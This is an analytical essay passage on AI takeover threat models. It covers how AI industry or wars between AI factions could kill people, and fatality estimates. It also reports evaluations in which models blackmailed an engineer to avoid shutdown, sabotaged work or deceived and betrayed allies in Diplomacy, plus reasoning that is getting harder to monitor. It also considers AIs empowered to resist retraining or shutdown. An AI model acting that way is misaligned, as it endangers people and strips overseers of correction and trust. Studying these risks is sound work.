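People can also die from the by-products of growth, even if nobody wants their land. Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that human bodies need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Engineers can already build machines that work under the sea, in space and on Mars. So most of the ways a powerful AI might transform Earth would suit machines better than people.

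Soares's examples are an AI that burns the living world as fuel and one that encloses the sun to collect its energy, leaving Earth to freeze. Christiano thinks it much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate.

Waste heat alone could kill people. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use on Earth doubled every year, the waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about thirteen years; if it doubled every month, in about thirteen months. The surface would become too hot for people to live on long before then.

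This route weakens a common argument that some people would survive. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued that killing nearly everyone is very hard because many people live in remote and harsh places. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that an AI might not bother to attack these people, but that they would still be exposed to the side effects of its industry.

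An AI could keep people alive in shelters while it ruined the rest of the planet. Greenblatt thinks this would delay a patient AI by less than a year and probably by less than a month. It could grow at full speed until shelters were easy to build, then pause to move people into them. In a race, waiting would still make the shelters easier to build, but a ten-day pause would give the rival the same 26% advantage whether it came early or late.

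### People as enemies or helpers

Soares argues that an AI might also have reason to kill people because a species able to build one superintelligence might build a second. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person with a minute share of its resources. This is a good answer for an AI that has already won, but an AI still at war could have used those guards against its rival.

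An AI would also have reason to attack people who helped its rival, for example by running the rival's power stations, repairing its data centres or commanding armies that protected it. The AI might even treat a whole country as part of the rival's war effort and attack people who had given no help, as Iraq did to the Barzani tribe in 1983.

Being useful could protect people too. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might avoid mass killing to keep human allies for a while. This would last only until robots could do the same work, much as the harkis were useful to France only while it was fighting in Algeria.

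Christiano thinks killing most people is a more plausible strategy for weak AIs than for very powerful ones, which could win without it. Greenblatt adds that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population, and that mass killing early could provoke a stronger response while an AI is still vulnerable. Commenters object that coup leaders want people to rule over, or at least foreign customers for the country's minerals, and that AIs might want neither.

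### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives numerical estimates for several of these routes. If one or more misaligned AIs take effectively all power, he expects about 50% of people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. These estimates do not cover a war between AIs that leaves people in control.

Three causes make up the chance of extinction. Greenblatt assigns 15% to industrial expansion, 4% to AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and 5% to the takeover itself, including violence to hold on to power. These add up to 24%, or about a quarter. In the other three-quarters of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people who die is therefore

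0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51.

The 15% for industrial expansion depends mostly on how often a small motive to keep people alive would be enough to save them. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have such a motive, partly because of trade, since aliens or other distant civilisations might reward AIs that spared their creators. He gives a 20% chance that the motive would not be enough, which leaves a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that it would save people.

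Competition between AIs is one of three reasons behind that 20%. Several AIs might be in a huge industrial race and unable to coordinate, so each would lose a lot by trying to protect people. The other two reasons are that an AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or might make a mistake and never get around to such a minor goal. Greenblatt gives no separate figure for the race. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs care much more about people, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on them, which would usually overcome these obstacles.

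The 20% would be much too low if closely matched AIs were already at war. The table uses an invented 60% for that case, and also shows the effect of a more pessimistic view of AI motives.

| Chance that AIs care slightly | Slight concern is enough, if it fails 20% of the time | Slight concern is enough, if it fails 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 34% |
| 15% | 12% | 6% |

If AIs would probably care a little about people, a war between them halves the chance that this care saves people, from 68% to 34%. If they would probably not care at all, people are already in great danger and a war adds little to it. So the argument that conflict between AIs is the main danger matters most to those who are fairly optimistic about what AIs would want.

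All of these figures are judgements, since nobody has seen an AI takeover. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he has changed his estimates a good deal. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then lowered it to about 20%. After writing the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction from 15% to perhaps 25%, partly because he was unsure what should count as extinction. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third.

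### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin responded in 2026 that an outcome in which about half of people die is unlikely. Levin expects either fairly few deaths or extinction.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight an AI that was boiling the oceans, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Another is that societies can keep deaths low until their defences fail, after which deaths rise very fast. In a pandemic, for example, the death rate can jump more than tenfold once hospitals are overwhelmed and drug factories close. Levin also compares the problem to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Finally, he thinks a misaligned AI might be irrational, so it might not work out how little it would lose by sparing people.

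Levin puts 29% on human extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, 8% on AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on AI killing fewer than 1%. These probabilities include futures in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die. Only the 89% is comparable to Greenblatt's 50%.

The two sets fit together if a takeover happens in exactly those 37% of futures where AI kills more than 1% of people, and about half of people die in the middle group:

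(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 = 0.89.

On that reading, Levin assumes that no AI takeover would spare nearly everyone, and this assumption affects his result more than any other. If AIs took over in another 20% of futures and killed almost nobody in those, the average would fall from 89% to 58%, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

The comparison with airliners is weak because everyone on board is in the same crash, while people are spread across a planet. Even in deliberate human persecutions, it has been common for many of the victims to die and many to survive, as happened to Jews in the occupied Netherlands and Belgium. Levin would answer that an advanced AI could have far more killing power than it needed. But two AIs at war would use most of that power on each other, and they might settle before ruining every region. A long war between AIs may therefore be one of the likelier ways for a large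 share of people to die and a large share to survive.

### Would the AIs care at all?

Many readers thought Greenblatt's 85% was far too high. One commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put the chance of AIs caring even a little at no more than 10–15%, and the chance of an AI getting such a motive from training at only 1%. The commenter argued that if developers could make an AI keep caring about people after it became superintelligent, their alignment work would probably have prevented the takeover. Soares similarly thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

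Others questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about people would give up a small share of its resources for them. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly preferred a world with people in it might still prefer one more galaxy of computers.

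Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring. Most people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy, because they think the inhabitants' own wishes count. He finds it plausible that AIs would pick up some of this attitude without much deliberate effort. The commenters consider it a human habit and see little reason to expect it in a machine.

This disagreement affects the estimates more than any other. If 15% replaces 85% in the table, the chance that slight concern saves people falls from 68% to 12%, a bigger drop than the invented war produces. Experiments on current AI systems may help a little, but they cannot show what a much more capable system would do once nobody could stop it.

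### Wars that nobody survives or nobody notices

In 2020, Critch and Krueger thought existing AI posed no risk of extinction, but they asked readers to consider a war between AI systems that left the environment unlivable for people. They suggested that the danger might come from how the systems interact. Two teams could each build a system that people would survive if it acted alone, but fighting between the two could still kill everyone, and no single developer would be responsible for the whole outcome.

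Critch and Krueger used the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a small example of harmful interaction. Trading programs owned by competing firms reacted to one another, and American share prices plunged within minutes. Their possible remedies for war between AIs were to warn developers early that their systems were becoming violent towards each other, so that the developers could recall them, or to use other AIs as peacekeepers.

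A war between AIs might also kill no one. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody imagines one AI destroying a rival before it becomes a threat, so quickly and quietly that people notice only that some very advanced AI systems have suddenly stopped working for no clear reason. People could still die if hospitals or power grids relied on the systems that failed, but probably far fewer than in a long war over factories and energy.

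The length of such a war would depend partly on the attack and defence times in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. A fast enough attack might end the fighting in hours. Slow attacks and quick defences might deter the AIs from fighting, but a war that did break out could last months or years. Throughout that time, each side would have a reason not to slow down to protect people.

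## Could a sympathetic AI faction protect people?

A faction that cared deeply about people might slow down to protect them even during a war with other AIs. It would also have to avoid losing the war and keep caring about people afterwards.

### Joining the AIs that support people

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that a sympathetic faction could protect people. Wu imagines AIs that have different goals and cannot destroy or control one another. If some support people and others want to remove them, people could join the supporters, defeat the hostile AIs and gradually convert those that are only partly helpful. The allies would not need to share every human aim. Wu accepts that people might choose their allies badly, but thinks having a choice is better than depending entirely on a single ruler.

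Even an AI that did not care about people might stop another from exterminating them if it thought its rival would gain more from their deaths. Wu cites a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman catches them both. But the fisherman was already stronger than either animal, whereas people would be weaker than the AIs.

It is also unclear how the friendly AIs would get rid of the hostile ones if no AI can destroy another. A coalition might manage it, but hostile AIs could form coalitions too, and Wu gives no reason to expect the friendly side to be larger or stronger.

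### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) offers a reason to think that AIs working for people could at least keep up with unfriendly ones. It considers the idea that people with similar resources and AI help can match whatever an unfriendly AI does to gain influence over the long-run future. They would gain about as much influence and could decide later how to use it.

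Suppose AIs working for people control 90% of the world's resources and an AI with unrelated aims controls the other 10%. We can think of people's share as nine blocks, each the same size as the rival's share. If every block can copy the rival's strategy, none of the ten shares has an advantage, and each should end up with about a tenth of the total on average. People would therefore keep about 90%.

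The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. The proof doesn't provide a good strategy for the first player, so people's AIs would have to be capable enough to find good strategies and carry them out.

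If the assumption held, even a sympathetic faction with only a tenth of the world's resources would keep about a tenth of a much larger economy, and could feed and shelter people with very little of that. But the argument is stronger when the sympathetic AIs are a majority. A single hostile faction facing nine sympathetic ones would have no allies, whereas nine hostile factions could agree to rob the tenth, as two AIs might agree to rob people.

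Christiano also lists ways the assumption could fail. AIs that serve people may be harder to build than AIs that simply compete well, in which case people's AIs would be less capable. Rivals might persuade people to give up their influence. People may also spend resources on their own lives, whereas an AI concerned only with the distant future would invest them.

The most important exception here is that people's bodies and habitat are easy to threaten. A rival AI can release a deadly virus, but the AIs working for people can't use the same attack against it, because it doesn't get ill. It can also keep copies of itself on several continents, while each person has only one body.

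A rival could use this weakness for blackmail. Suppose a faction has resources worth 10 and values people's survival at 6. A rival threatens to release a virus unless the faction hands over 5. The faction does better by giving in, and the rival can then make the threat again. A faction that valued people's survival at 1 would refuse, so a rival would gain less by threatening people. The faction could try to build a reputation for never giving in, but it might have to let people die the first time a rival tested it. Vaccines and shelters would help more because they weaken the threat.

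Human control could also slow the faction down. An AI that waits until people understand and approve each move will tend to lose to one that doesn't wait. Christiano answers that an AI can act on what people would want if they thought it through, which usually includes gaining resources and keeping people in charge of them. People then wouldn't need to understand every step, but they would have less chance of noticing if the AI had misjudged what they wanted.

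### How an AI patron would differ from a human one

Like a human patron, an AI faction might protect people both because it cared about them and because they were useful. At first, people could help because they own the data centres and chip factories, repair the machines, and have governments that can give an AI legal authority. Robots and better AIs would gradually make most of this help unnecessary, perhaps before the war ended. Protection would then depend on how much, and for how long, the faction valued people for their own sake.

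Barzani could not change how much the Shah cared about the Kurds, but AI developers choose the data and rewards that shape an AI's values, and they can test it in thousands of invented situations before relying on it. This is probably the best reason to expect people to do better than past clients. But the tests may not reveal an AI's real motives, because people can still retrain today's AIs or switch them off, which would give even an indifferent AI reason to behave well if it understood its position.

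Copying could make an AI faction's loyalty last. Changes in how a state makes policy can undermine its promises to allies, but an AI faction could keep running the same model, with no elections or heirs to change its policy. Wu adds that the parts of an AI system can all share its goals, so it could avoid the disloyalty that weakens human organisations.

But copies also share their flaws. Suppose each of ten AIs has an 80% chance of caring about people. If these chances are independent, the chance that none of them cares is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. If the ten are copies of one model, that chance is 20%. Models from different companies would fall in between, since the companies use similar training methods. A trick that turned one copy against people might also work on all the others.

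If developers find that a model cares too little about people, they can retrain it, an option nobody had with de Gaulle's government in 1962. But a hacker, a hostile government or a rival AI that gained control of the model could retrain it too. Developers might try to prevent any further changes to its values, but then they couldn't correct their own mistakes.

### Training that carried over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well good behaviour carries over from training to very different situations. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI working for a company learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and some models used the affair to blackmail the engineer. The researchers combined this test with two others, in which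 the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller set achieved the same result with examples in which a person, rather than the AI, faces an ethical problem and asks the AI for advice. It had about 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), one twenty-eighth as many as the larger set. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character, the rate was 19%.

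The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader test of its behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests was less reliable. After this kind of training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from those in its training.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later training with rewards.

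This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train a sympathetic faction, because nobody can rehearse a war between advanced AIs. But the tests measured whether a model would harm people for its own ends, not whether it would give up a large advantage to protect them. Kutasov and colleagues used mainly small and mid-sized models and say their tests cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations.

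The experiments also leave it unclear whose values the training changes. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on Anthropic's principles, models gave different answers about what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and so did the more advanced Claude Opus 4.5. If good behaviour depends partly on a model seeing itself as a particular character, a rival might weaken its loyalty by getting it to play a different character.

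Other experiments also suggest that AIs could do much of the work of making other AIs safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the AI systems had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods that 28 experienced human researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing. But each of the ten problems already had a public test, and no such test exists for whether an AI would stand by people once it no longer needed them.

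### Training that did not

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to repeat an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour well beyond those traits. They succeeded with one small open model, which also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on the other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

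Anthropic's own interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside its models, are less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why* might suggest. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both views can be right, because some kinds of training carry over to new situations much better than others, and developers can't yet reliably predict which ones will.

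It is also becoming harder to check what a model intends by reading its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers are developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity instead. If these work well, people could learn much more about an AI patron's motives than the Kurds or the harkis could learn about their patrons'.

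Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affected their behaviour across many situations. The independent evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

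An AI faction strong enough to defend people would also be strong enough to do great harm, and models may be getting closer to that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automating AI research. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but removed nothing.

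Researchers disagree about how much good behaviour in current models should count for. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were fairly well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would, but remained very worried about future models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts the measurements themselves, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well may only have learned to do well on tests.

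### Do AIs side with AIs?

A model could favour other AIs over people without planning to harm anyone. In *AI–AI bias* (PNAS, 2025), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by a language model. The models usually preferred the item that a model had described. For products described by GPT-4, they did so 89% of the time, compared with 36% for a small group of human judges. For scientific papers, the figures were 78% and 61%.

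The models may simply prefer their own writing style, without feeling any loyalty to other AIs or even recognising which text an AI wrote. The effect could still matter to people who depend on an AI patron. If a rival AI and a human government each made their case to the patron, it might find the rival's message more persuasive for reasons unrelated to its content.

In July 2026, large numbers of AI agents coordinated without permission in an attack on another company's systems, which is more direct evidence that AIs can work together against people's wishes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) discusses the attack.

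Strategy games offer some evidence on whether models keep alliances. In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep promises. In 2022, Meta entered an AI called Cicero in 40 online games against people. It finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

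Meta had trained Cicero to be largely honest with its partners. In *AI deception*, Park and colleagues (2024) reviewed its games and found that it still deceived some of them. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to trick England into leaving the North Sea open to attack. It then offered England support there. Cicero's messages were supposed to match the moves it was planning, but this did not stop it from changing its plans later and attacking an ally.

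In 2025 the media company Every had 18 language models play Diplomacy, seven at a time. OpenAI's o3 won most often and was good at deceiving the others. In one game Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning with Claude Opus 4 as a loyal ally. o3 persuaded Claude to change sides by promising that four players could share a draw, which the rules did not allow. It then betrayed Claude and won.

These games are weak evidence of what the models would do in a real conflict. Betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy, so a model that lies in it may only be playing well. The models are also old. Still, the Claude example shows how a sympathetic faction might fail while remaining sympathetic. Claude abandoned its ally for what it took to be a peaceful solution, and a faction that wanted to spare people a war might likewise accept a false peace.

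### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. This would give even an AI that did not care about people a reason to leave them in peace, because trade gives both sides something to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think a bare promise not to switch AIs off would be much less useful, because people would still gain by breaking it whenever an AI looked dangerous.

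A simple calculation shows when this could work. Let g be what trade with people is worth to an AI in each period, and let the AI value each period at a fraction δ of the one before. Trading indefinitely is worth g/(1 − δ). If the AI could take people's property for a one-off gain of G, but would lose the trade, it does better by staying at peace when

g/(1 − δ) > G.

If g is 2 and δ is 0.98, peaceful trade is worth 100 to the AI, so it would pass up a chance to seize property worth 60. If robots took over most human work and g fell to 0.5, peaceful trade would be worth only 25, and the AI would do better to attack.

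Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can continue even if AIs become better than people at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because typing takes time away from surgery. In the same way, a busy AI might pay people to do work it could do better itself. But an AI that can easily copy itself is less short of time than a surgeon. The theory also implies only that both sides gain something from trade, not that people would earn enough to live on.

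Legal rights might help a sympathetic faction more directly, by letting it own data centres, hire other AIs and pay for people's defence without a company's permission. People could also offer an indifferent AI a contract to protect them, with payment spread over many years. This would give it a reason to keep protecting them after the war, much as Spain's continuing need for soldiers protected Tlaxcala.

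But AIs that do not care about people would have the same rights. They could grow rich legally and use their wealth to buy weapons or influence laws. An AI that owned its own computers would also be harder to retrain or shut down if its developers discovered that something had gone wrong. Contracts protect people only if courts and police enforce them, as native nations learned after the Treaty of Ghent. If AIs came to control the police and the army, people would again depend on those AIs' goals.

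### Countries without leading AI

Whole countries may also become clients. If the most powerful AIs belong to the United States and China, countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could fall far behind in wealth and military strength. One option is to support a superpower and hope it wins. For this to go well, the patron has to get ahead of its rival, keep control of its own AI and avoid a devastating war. If these had chances of 50%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the earlier ones had gone well, all three would happen only 28% of the time. Even then, the client would have to hope that a patron with overwhelming power treated it well.

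Countries with something scarce to offer could try to bargain now. Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that produce the most advanced ones, and the United States wants its allies' help against China. In return, these countries could demand access to the best AI models on the same terms as American companies, including for their armed forces. Access might be enough to keep them fairly rich, because much of AI's value comes from combining it with factories, skilled workers and trusted businesses, many of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, they may keep only a small part of that value.

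This bargaining works only if the United States might lose smaller countries' support. A country that could never side with China would have little leverage if Washington refused its requests. Like the Haudenosaunee after France left, smaller countries would be in trouble if one superpower pulled far ahead or the two made a deal. Turning to China would also be risky, especially for democracies that rely on American troops.

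A more ambitious proposal is for the leading country to build AIs that refuse to be used against other countries. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked and defend itself, but its AIs would not help it attack an ally or take over its government. Other countries would then have less reason to sabotage American data centres or threaten war to stop the United States getting ahead. In the terms used earlier for patrons, the AIs' concern for these countries would not depend on whether they were useful.

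Making the refusal permanent would be difficult. A future president could order engineers to retrain the AI, replace it with a more obedient one or destroy the data centres it runs on. To prevent this, the AI would need enough power to resist the American government and its armed forces. The United States would have to hand over political and military control to a machine, with no way to take it back. If training had given the AI the wrong values, or if it misunderstood what counted as an attack, nobody could correct it.

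Other countries would also struggle to check that such a promise was binding. Inspectors might be able to confirm how developers had trained an AI, but they would find it much harder to predict whether the government could later overrule it.

A weaker version would leave people in control. Smaller countries could ask to see the rules that govern American military AI, and press for them to forbid breaches of international law. The United States could still change the rules, but if inspectors could see the change, other countries would have some warning. They would need to ask early, because their leverage will shrink if the United States pulls further ahead. A government might also hand control to its AIs gradually, as it came to trust them with more decisions. That would be easier for voters to accept, but they might not be able to tell when they were about to lose the power to take control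 back.
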